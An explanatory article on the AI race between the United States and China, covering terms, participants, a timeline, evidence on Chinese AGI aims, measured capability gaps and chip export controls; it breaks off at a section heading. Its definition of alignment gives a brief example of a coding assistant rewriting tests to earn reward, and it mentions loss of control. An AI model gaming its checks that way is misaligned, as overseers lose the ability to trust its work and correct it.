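# The AI race between democracies and rival states, and whether it can be managed

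## What is the AI race, and who is in it?

The AI race is a competition in which states or companies speed up the development of artificial intelligence (AI) because they fear a rival will get there first. Politicians and journalists mostly use the term for the rivalry between the United States and China. In July 2025 the White House published a policy titled "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan". In the plan's opening lines, quoted in Asia Times, it declared a race for "global dominance" and said it was imperative that "the United States and its allies" win, as America had won the space race. Some critics doubt that states are in such a race, and others think racing is itself the main danger.

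### Terms

An arms race is a build-up of military power by two or more states in response to each other. During the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union each enlarged their nuclear arsenals as the other's grew. Many arms races arise from a security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, and they respond in kind. A country that builds missile defences to protect its cities also weakens its neighbour's ability to retaliate, so the neighbour builds more missiles, even if neither country wants a war.

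A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a frontier model in 2026, but GPT-4, which led the field in 2023, no longer is.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. An example would be a single system that could stand in for a competent lawyer, programmer and accountant. Definitions vary, which matters for any talk of a race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) requires AGI to at least equal the most competent humans on most cognitive tasks. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) sets a higher bar, describing AGI that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is close to what other writers call superintelligence.

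Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. Such a system might do a decade of a research institute's work in a week, but nobody has built one. President Trump, however, uses "super intelligence" or "SI" for AI of every kind, and the White House said in September 2026 that China had agreed to the term, as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two governments is therefore about AI in general.

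Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. If developers reward a programming assistant whenever its code passes a set of tests, it may learn to rewrite the tests and earn the reward for code that doesn't work. With a far more capable system, the worry is loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their aims.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. If one state's AI could locate all of an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, the enemy could no longer count on striking back after an attack, so its nuclear weapons would do little to deter one. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts fear this, while the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat even a superintelligence.

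### Three competitions with one name

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies compete to sell access to their models to businesses and the public, and a company that falls behind loses revenue, staff and investors. This competition is easy to observe, and it would continue even if China had no AI industry. It overlaps with the pursuit of AGI, because several of these companies say they want to build it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a critic who argues that the American-Chinese race for dominance is largely a fiction, and that the real race to AGI is between mostly American companies.

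Armed forces compete over military uses of AI, such as drones that find their own targets, software that sorts sensor data, and systems that help commanders plan. Little of this requires a frontier model, let alone AGI. A drone can recognise a tank using a small, narrow program. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) treats the spread of such systems as close to certain and already visible. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea are learning from one another's experience, battlefield-tested systems are moving along established routes, and several states are spending more on autonomous weapons.

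The third competition is among states trying to be first to AGI or superintelligence in the hope of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. It alarms people most but has the least evidence behind it. Rendall and colleagues observe that secrecy and technology controls are not yet as extensive as they were in the nuclear arms race, and they doubt that China is trying to reach superintelligence first.

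Official documents switch between these competitions without acknowledging it. The commissioners wanted the United States to race to AGI. Eight months later, the White House said on its *AI Action Plan* website that whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain the economic and security benefits. Such an ecosystem consists largely of customers, suppliers and standards, and one of the executive orders dated the same day promotes exports of American AI technology. A country could build the largest ecosystem without reaching AGI first, or reach AGI first with a small share of the world market. Evidence about one competition is therefore weak evidence about the others. For example, Chinese success in drones or cheap commercial models does not show that Beijing is close to superintelligence or wants to build it.

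### How well "arms race" fits

The label suits the military competition best. It fits the rest less well, for at least three reasons. The first is that private companies build frontier models, largely with investors' money, and sell them to customers at home and abroad, whereas governments ordered, paid for and owned nuclear weapons from the start. A government that wants its side to go faster or slower therefore has to persuade, pay or compel those companies.

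Most use of AI is also civilian. Unlike a missile silo, a single data centre can serve schools, banks and an air force, so rival governments watching from outside cannot tell how much of what they see is a military build-up. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is far harder to count than planes or missiles, and that current tests of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. This makes it easy to overestimate or underestimate a rival.

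Talk of an AI race combines the military stakes of an arms race with the urgency of a sprint. Strictly speaking, an arms race has no finish line and continues until the parties tire, settle or fight. The case for hurrying on AI, however, assumes that there is a finish line and that whoever reaches it first keeps the prize. But nobody agrees on what reaching it would look like. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave a 50% chance of AI outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Estimates have shortened considerably since then, and a few authors maintain that AGI is already here. If they are right, AGI arrived without visibly changing the balance of power.

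The term "race" may be too strong even for weapons. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* leaves open whether current spending is a real arms race or ordinary modernisation. Armies replace old equipment anyway, so the spending is an arms race only if each side is buying because the other is. The danger also depends on whether the new weapons favour attack or defence. In Ukraine, cheap drones and dense sensor coverage have arguably meant ruinous losses for massed armoured assaults, which helps the defender. A neighbour's build-up is less frightening when its weapons are better at holding ground than at taking it. The study therefore expects arms-race dynamics to intensify but calls the added risk of war between great powers uncertain and possibly modest.

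People also have reasons to use the label that have little to do with its accuracy. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how policymakers and industry leaders, above all in the United States but also in China, have invoked an arms race since 2022 to resist regulation at home and reduce international initiatives to statements of principle. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in August 2026 of the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". His company would profit from both. The description may still be accurate, but a company's warning about China is weaker evidence than a warning from someone with no financial stake.

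The security dilemma still applies, because it requires only two governments that fear each other's progress, and private ownership or civilian use does not remove that fear. China's State Council, the country's cabinet, reasoned this way in its 2017 AI plan, translated in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). The State Council wrote that developed countries were treating AI as a major strategy for competitiveness and national security, and that China had to seize the initiative too. American officials now cite China as a reason to move fast.

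### The participants

Most of the leading laboratories are American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. They run their models largely on chips designed by Nvidia, also an American company. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, which is one reason it comes up so often in discussions of the race.

The American government influences these companies as a customer, as a regulator and through export controls, which require a licence to sell certain goods to certain countries or customers. Concern about China predates the present administration. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes reporters for the news site Axios, who recalled that every background conversation with President Biden's senior officials about AI came back to keeping China from getting there first. Trump says much the same in public: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But his administration has acted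 less consistently, allowing Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that Washington has not fully adopted a racing posture either.

China's best-known developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu, are companies too. The State Council listed "market-dominant" development among the principles of its plan, meaning that firms choose the technical path while the state plans, supports, regulates and guards security. The plan also called for civil-military integration, with technology flowing both ways between civilian and military users. On paper, then, commercial and military competition are less separate in China than the developers' status as companies suggests.

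Russia competes mainly in military AI. It can test AI-enabled weapons in the war it is fighting and share the lessons with its partners, but it has no frontier AI laboratory.

The allies of the United States do little frontier AI development of their own. France has Mistral, which ranks below the leading American developers. DeepMind is based in London, but Google has owned it since 2014. The allies have other kinds of influence. Dutch and Japanese firms make machines that chip factories depend on, the European Union writes rules for a large market, and Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models. When politicians talk about the democracies winning the race, they are mostly talking about a handful of American companies and the American government. The allies might share in a victory, but they have little say over how fast the race moves.

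### Timeline

The race between states went from planning documents to the agenda of summits in about nine years.

- 20 July 2017: China's State Council released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. It aimed to make China the world's primary AI innovation centre by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The authors admitted in the same text that China lagged in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips.
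- 1 September 2017: President Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, as Meyer reported in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* (2017). People quote the rest of his remarks less often. According to the Associated Press in *Putin* (2017), he also called a monopoly "strongly undesirable" and promised that Russia would share its know-how.
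- 7 October 2022: the US Commerce Department restricted China's ability to buy and to make certain high-end chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security, in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), justified the step by the chips' military applications.
- 19 November 2024: the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, after the American wartime project that built the atomic bomb. The proposal came first among 32 recommendations. It included multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies and a priority rating from the defence secretary for the goods they need. All 12 commissioners voted for the report.
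- 23 July 2025: the White House published "Winning the Race". Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, describes its aim as lasting American supremacy over China, by way of innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security.
- May 2026: Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Beijing. A joint Board of Trade followed.
- September 2026: Xi came to Washington. The White House announced the dialogue on AI and a communication channel for serious incidents, without making clear what would count as one.
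- 19 November 2026: the two men met again in Shenzhen, for the third time that year according to The Straits Times in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Three days earlier Washington had restricted remote access to advanced chips. Xi called for AI to remain under human control, as the Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump, in the account that WFTV carried in *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026), vowed to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate the technology. Both then sat down with Putin.

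### Two opposed claims

One camp holds that the democracies must win. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in his June 2024 essay series, *Situational Awareness*. He feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent, and he wanted the United States to compete fiercely to stay ahead. He also thought a lead would improve safety, because the leading country could use some of that time for alignment work at the critical moment. The argument depends on three assumptions: that building superintelligence first brings lasting power, that rivals will keep going whatever the United States does, and that a government in the lead would slow down when caution called for it.

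The other camp holds that the race itself is the greatest danger. Rendall and colleagues name three ways it could end badly for the United States: a rival overtakes it, the competition sets off a war, or people lose control of the AI they have built. They want Washington to put safety first, both on its own and together with China, and to avoid provoking a race that all humanity could lose. This argument assumes that racing makes developers less careful and that American restraint would not simply hand the lead to someone no more careful. Whether restraint would do that depends largely on what China is trying to build.

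## Is China racing to build superintelligence?

Chinese companies compete hard in AI, and the government wants the technology used in every part of the economy. But people who have read the same Chinese documents disagree about whether China's leaders are also trying to reach superintelligence before the United States.

### The race as an American story

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk and governance at the University of Cambridge, argues that China is not racing to build superintelligence. In his essay "The Most Dangerous Fiction", which Rendall and colleagues quote, he concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* reproduces his reasoning that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that people in China mostly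 do not describe AI development that way. He does not deny that the US and China are rivals in AI.

In 2025 he and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, set out the Chinese evidence in The Wire China, drawing on policy documents, Communist Party journals and the views of government advisers. Most of the influential advisers doubt that AGI is imminent, and think current methods are a promising step towards it but probably not enough. The top leaders have not made AGI a national target. A 2024 resolution on reform, which Xi Jinping helped draft, is about economic development and escaping dependence on foreign technology. It led to a law promising private companies stronger rights, which fits poorly with preparing for a state-run AGI project. When Chinese models began to match Western ones in 2024, the government responded by pushing harder for AI adoption.

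"When the Chips Are Down", an April 2026 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, examines who spread the race story in the United States. Liu, a journalist, recounts the findings in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In 2017, according to the New Yorker, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep pace. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2024 Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, paid for a website claiming that a California bill requiring safety tests on powerful models would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments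 on the AI Action Plan and used China to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

The story of a race with China can support opposite policies. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants tighter chip export controls so that China cannot build powerful AI first. Nvidia, which wants to sell the chips, argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. People also disagree about what winning means. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that Altman and Amodei say a more democratic world depends on democracies reaching AGI before authoritarian states do. David Sacks, as the White House's AI adviser, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology, and his colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction.

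The story is not false just because people profit from it, and Liu accepts that some who tell it are sincere and have legitimate concerns. The two sides' funding also overlaps. The foundation Open Philanthropy is the main funder of Transformer and has also paid for work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which Liu counts among the influences on President Biden's China strategy.

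### What Beijing says it wants

In August 2025, the State Council issued "AI Plus", its main policy for spreading AI. The policy promotes the use of large models and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) in research, industry, consumer goods and public administration, with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. Liu points out that the text does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and that its most urgent aims are to boost the economy and cope with demographic problems.

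In its five-year plan of March 2026, the Chinese government undertakes to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", wording that Liu considers too cautious to commit China to any particular approach. The Chinese term is also closer to "general-purpose AI", so an official who uses it may be thinking of software that works in many industries rather than machines that are smarter than people. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's top economic planning body, has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which all transformed economies and which no country kept to itself.

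Chinese industry is behaving much as these documents suggest it would. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, China installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than the rest of the world combined, while American factories installed about 34,000. In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Kyle Chan describes Chinese developers as competing to make models cheaper to run, attract users, and build the models into cars, phones and robots. Meanwhile, the four biggest American spenders on AI had announced $650 billion of spending for 2026.

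Chinese officials restated their position in September 2026, after Amodei published an essay calling for a global slowdown. He wrote that a slowdown would require China's cooperation, but also that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" and that Washington should keep restricting chip sales. Two days later Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, replied that fearmongering and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) also reported an essay by a senior Chinese security official, who accused "certain nations" of using their advantages in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere. The Global Times called Amodei's essay a Cold War playbook. In the remarks that KPBS quoted, the Chinese critics objected to containment, but none of them claimed that China meant to reach superintelligence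 first or offered to slow down.

### The evidence that China wants AGI too

Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, sees the same record as a steady advance towards AGI. The State Council's 2017 plan listed theory for general AI models among its research aims. In 2018 Xi urged scientists to venture into the "uncharted zones" of AI. In 2020 the city of Beijing and the science ministry backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), and in 2023 the city published measures to pool computing power and explore "new paths toward AGI". Anhui province, Shanghai and the Chinese Academy of Sciences followed with their own programmes. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the party's senior leadership, to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. Johnson argues that adoption and frontier research are parts of one strategy,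 in which adoption brings in revenue and sustains the party's legitimacy while breakthroughs free China from foreign technology.

Johnson makes a good case that Chinese officials want AGI research and are willing to pay for it. He has less evidence that they are in a hurry, or that they want superintelligence. He acknowledges that Xi did not use the term AGI in 2018. The term is also missing from the phrases he translates from AI Plus, whose aims he calls "AGI-adjacent". Some of the local schemes look more like ordinary industrial promotion than the Manhattan Project. One was a competition for applications of general AI that drew more than 120 companies to Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia with a cluster of data centres.

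CSET makes the more modest and more defensible claim that China leads the United States in spreading AI through society but has not played down its state-sponsored pursuit of AGI. China also funds several approaches at once: large language models (the kind of system behind ChatGPT), AI modelled on the brain, and "embodied" AI, which learns by acting in the physical world. Several leading Chinese scientists think embodied AI is the most likely way to reach some early form of AGI. If they are right, using robots in factories both spreads AI and slightly advances AGI research, so China's enthusiasm for robots is poor evidence that it has no interest in AGI. It is equally poor evidence that China is racing to build AGI the American way, by scaling up language models. Zhu Songchun, who runs BIGAI, doubts that this approach will lead to AGI at all.

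Some Chinese executives talk about AGI the way American ones do. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, calls it his goal. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming (Eddie Wu), called AGI a certainty and artificial superintelligence "the ultimate goal". Alibaba sells cloud computing, so Wu's predictions deserve the same suspicion as those of American executives with something to sell. Such ambitions also have less money behind them in China than in America. Zhipu, another developer that says it is pursuing AGI, has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI.

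China's military programmes are weak evidence of whether it is racing to build superintelligence, because most of what armed forces want from AI doesn't require a frontier model. Chinese strategists study how AI might help in a war with the United States, but many foreign analysts, and apparently most Chinese ones, have judged that the People's Liberation Army is still working out how to use AI in its current operations.

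A third possibility is that China intends to let the Americans work out how to build superintelligence and then catch up. *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's Fast Follower* quotes an observer who describes a "quiet confidence" that China can stay close enough, helped by national plans for chips, data centres and electricity. American security agencies gave this reading some support in September 2026, when they accused Chinese developers of large-scale "distillation", or training a model on the outputs of a better one. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless and said that many AI companies use the technique. Under this strategy China would not need to win, but it would need to avoid falling too far behind, so it would probably speed up if it thought the Americans were close.

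All of these readings rely heavily on what a secretive state chooses to publish, and a secret programme would not appear in the five-year plan. The public documents still have some value because provincial officials take their priorities from them. Beijing could hardly mobilise the whole country for a goal that its central plans barely mention, although it could start a small project in secret. Instructions to the party's own officials are also better evidence than remarks to foreign journalists, so Xi's words to the Politburo deserve more weight than Guo's press conference.

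### How a false belief can start a race

Suppose that China is not racing to superintelligence but American leaders think it is. Their mistake could come true in five steps.

1. American companies and analysts tell Washington that China is racing.
2. Washington restricts chip exports, loosens rules at home and announces that it means to win.
3. Beijing sees these measures but not the mistaken belief behind them, and concludes that the United States wants dominance and might use it against China.
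4. Chinese officials who favour a crash programme gain influence over those who favour caution. The state takes closer control of chips and researchers and shares less with the outside world.
5. American intelligence agencies notice the change, and the people who first warned of a race now seem to have been right.

By then they are right, because each government has good reason to fear the other's programme and neither can safely stop alone. Rendall and colleagues also argue that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to if the belief that there is a race spreads. They compare the technology companies to earlier groups that had privileged information and stood to gain from exaggerating a foreign threat.

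The first two steps have already happened, and Chinese complaints about containment suggest that the third has too. There are only hints of the fourth, though one remark describes the mechanism exactly. Samm Sacks, an American researcher on Chinese technology policy, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House released its AI Action Plan in July 2025. At one meeting, a Chinese participant said that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

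Washington and Beijing both contributed to the cycle. Liu dates American fears of losing an AI race to China's 2017 plan, which the State Council justified by pointing to what developed countries were doing. Xi called for Chinese control of key technologies in 2018, four years before the main American chip controls, so his drive for self-reliance is not just a reaction to them. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI race for strategic advantage* (2018) that talk of a race could encourage corner-cutting and raise the risk of conflict, but they accepted that this talk reflected real changes, including China's announcement of ambitious goals.

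The cycle also doesn't have to run to the end. In the late 1950s many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union led in missiles, but both sides knew that missiles worked. AGI is different, because Beijing will join a race for it only if it thinks AGI is possible and within reach. If its advisers think AGI is far off, American haste may look to them like an expensive mistake. The Chinese scholar Di Dongsheng, for example, regards his country's AI industry as more resilient than the American companies, according to the introduction to Di in *China's AI Strategy*. Others think a race is already under way, including Ferguson (2026), who describes two barely controlled races in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, one among a handful of companies and the other between the two superpowers.

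### Signs that would tell the two races apart

Public statements can mislead, so it helps to ask what a government would have to do differently if it were racing to build superintelligence rather than just to adopt AI.

| Sign | Race to superintelligence | Race to adopt AI | China so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | The state gathers them into a few huge clusters to train frontier models | Companies, cities and public services all get a share | No concerted move to centralise computing power (Transformer) |
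| Organisation | The state runs one project and puts the best researchers in it | The state sets targets and supports many competing companies | Many companies and local schemes, and no sign of a Manhattan-type project as of 2025 (The Wire China) |
| Secrecy | Developers keep their best models and methods to themselves | Developers publish models to win users | Most leading models are free to download (Brookings) |
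| Foreign chips | The state buys every advanced chip it can get | The state accepts slower progress to build up its own suppliers | Beijing limited imports of Nvidia's H200 to favour Chinese chips (Brookings) |

Secrecy is the hardest of these to interpret. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States over security concerns. Such advice might protect an AGI project, but it would also protect ordinary trade secrets. Free models are ambiguous too, because a company that is behind might give them away to win customers, then stop once it was ahead. Chips are more informative, since a large training cluster needs buildings and a great deal of electricity, which are difficult to hide. If DeepSeek and Alibaba stopped publishing their models just as large numbers of chips moved to a single operator,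 that would be much stronger evidence than either change alone.

By these signs, China is not currently racing to superintelligence, but it is harder to tell whether it is unwilling or merely unable. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, told Liu that betting everything on computing power would make no sense for Chinese laboratories, which have fewer advanced chips and less capital than their American rivals. The absence of a giant state cluster may therefore reflect a shortage of chips as much as a lack of ambition. The limits on H200 imports suggest unwillingness, because Beijing turned away chips it could have had. But a government preparing for a long contest might also limit imports, to secure customers for its own chip industry.

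China is probably racing to use AI and to stop depending on other countries for it, while doing some work on AGI in case the Americans are right about it. If it had enough chips, the government could quickly decide to race to build superintelligence too.

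## How large is the American lead, and do chip controls preserve it?

American companies still build the most capable models. Most estimates from 2026 put China's best models four to nine months behind, and the American lead in chips and money is wider. Since 2022 the US government has tried to preserve its lead by restricting the chips that China can buy. The controls probably slow Chinese developers down but do little to stop them from copying American models. A lead of a few months would help safety only under conditions that do not hold today.

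### Measuring the gap

Analysts usually measure the lead as the time since the best American models were as capable as the best Chinese models are now. Epoch AI, a research institute, does this with its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses its own tests, some of them unpublished. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, and CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June by Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), was somewhat closer to the frontier than DeepSeek's model. Stanford University's AI Index, summarised in Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026), simply compares scores, as does Bloomberg Intelligence, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026).

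| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best American and best Chinese models since 2023, on many benchmarks combined | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) and the American frontier, in five fields | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) and GPT-5.2 (December 2025), which performed about equally well | About 6 months |
| Stanford, in Caixin Global | Scores of the top American and Chinese models | 2.7% |
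| Bloomberg Intelligence, in The Business Times | Scores on LiveBench, a set of questions, puzzles and tasks, in September 2026 | 3% |

A small difference in scores can hide a large difference in ability, which is why the months and the percentages seem to contradict each other. CAISI assigns each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. On CAISI's scale, every 400 points of ability multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are about 14 times as high. If DeepSeek solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 93% of the time. But if DeepSeek solves an easier task 96% of the time, GPT-5.5 can do less than four percentage points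 better, so the two models will look almost equal on a benchmark made up mostly of easy tasks.

CAISI's results follow this pattern. DeepSeek came within three points of GPT-5.5 on each of three sets of competition mathematics, but scored 44% against 78% on an unpublished test of translating software from one programming language to another. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, its model matched American ones that were only two months old. CAISI may have a motive to choose unflattering tests, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also writes the chip controls. But it committed to its tests in advance and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check its set-up. *How far behind are open models* also found that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It cautions that private testers often reach Chinese models through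 outside hosting companies, which may run them badly. CAISI avoided this by running DeepSeek's model itself.

The gap also changes with every release. When Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's ranking in July 2026, Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). By mid-September K3 was ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). In late November its successor scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* predicts a gap of up to nine months, though it notes that Artificial Analysis had just changed its method in ways that disadvantaged Chinese models. Epoch AI's three-year average is a better guide than any one month's ranking.

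Governments worry most about hacking ability, where the gap has been measured separately. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cyber tasks. Kimi K3 did worse than its general ranking would suggest. For their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI tested it on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over. It reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. In 41 attempts to exploit known flaws, it never managed to run code of its choosing on the target, while the best American models did so about 20 times.

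The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation from American models may explain Kimi K3's weakness at hacking. This is plausible because the public versions of American models have safeguards against hacking requests, so a model trained on their answers learns little about hacking.

### Open and closed models

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download and run it. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. This measures the gap between open and closed models, which can differ from the gap between China and the United States even though most leading Chinese models are open and most leading American ones are closed. Tom's Hardware comes close to treating the two gaps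 as the same, since its nine-month figure builds on an estimate by Mozilla for open-weight models.

But this comparison sorts models by whether their weights are published, not by country. Epoch AI's data include closed Chinese models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, and open American ones, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The open-closed gap would disappear if OpenAI published the weights of its best model, and widen if Moonshot and DeepSeek stopped publishing theirs, without any change in what Chinese developers can build. In the spring of 2026 the strongest Chinese model in Epoch AI's data, Kimi K2.6, was open, so the open-closed gap was probably similar to the gap between American and Chinese models. The two could diverge as Chinese companies keep more of their best work closed, as Alibaba has done with the larger version of Qwen 4.

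Neither gap accounts for models that developers have trained but not disclosed. An American or Chinese company might have more advanced models than those in its products.

### Chips, money and adoption

The American advantage in computing power is much larger than the advantage in test scores. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese developer Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5, which it released in January 2026. It estimates that OpenAI used about 11 times as many for GPT-5, which came out five months earlier, and that xAI used about 86 times as many for Grok 4, though it labels both American figures speculative. Yet Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, between Grok 4's 147 and GPT-5's 150. A developer that follows others can use much less computing power, because they have already found out which methods work. This may be why China is months rather than years behind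 despite a tenfold disadvantage in computing power.

Individual Chinese chips are also weaker. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia's Rubin R200 can do up to 25 times as many low-precision calculations per second as Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT and has twice the memory. China could in principle compensate by using more chips, and it generates about twice as much electricity as the United States to run them. But Zilan Qian, a researcher at the governance institute GovAI, thinks the real constraint is the supply of advanced chips and memory. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* adds that spare power is no use without chips and that industry consumes almost two thirds of China's electricity.

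The United States also has more money and keeps most of the researchers it attracts. Private AI investment there came to $285.9 billion in Stanford's latest count. According to Qian, of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth as much as American ones and have less computing power to test new ideas.

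Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks such comparisons are a poor guide to which country will become more powerful. In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he argues that countries gained most from past industrial revolutions by spreading a general-purpose technology through the whole economy, whether or not they had invented it. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States rose further by using machine tools across many industries. In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics, while American firms made wider use of computers. In Ding's view, the successful countries managed this because they trained large numbers of ordinary engineers who could adapt the technology to local needs. If AI follows the same course over several decades, a seven-month lead at the frontier will hardly matter.

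It is less clear which country this favours. CSET thinks China is ahead in spreading AI, whereas Ding's earlier work found China better at inventing technologies than at spreading them. Chinese companies seem to be betting on adoption. Short of the best chips, they have concentrated on open models that are "good enough" for most customers (DW, 2026). Ding's history is also a poor guide to the scenario that advocates of racing fear most, in which AI does most AI research. A lead of months might then grow quickly, and the country behind would not have decades to adopt what the leader had built.

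### How the chip controls work

Chips are easier to control than software because few factories can make the best ones and every chip must be physically shipped to its buyer. For the same reasons, inspectors might count chips under a future treaty. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides who needs an export licence based on the chip, the destination and the customer.

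BIS rates a chip mainly by its total processing performance (TPP), roughly the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of about 16,000. Exporting a chip to certain countries requires a licence if its TPP, or its performance for its size, is above a set threshold. The strictest rules apply to Country Group D:5, the states under an American arms embargo. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the group includes China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 others. Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026) explains that since November 2023 a supplier has also needed a licence to send such chips to any firm whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in one of these countries, wherever the firm itself is.

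A licence requirement may or may not amount to a ban, depending largely on how officials treat applications. They may presume denial, judge case by case, or presume approval, as they now do for most sales to the United Arab Emirates.

Until January 2026, US officials presumed they would refuse licences to export Nvidia's H200 chip to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then introduced case-by-case review for the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips. Sellers must certify that American buyers have enough chips, submit the goods to independent testing in the United States, and check who will use them, including remotely, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 20 November 2026 that the H200 was still the best chip China could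 buy under licence. He also described a "paucity of orders", which he attributed to China's efforts to build its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

### The rule of November 2026

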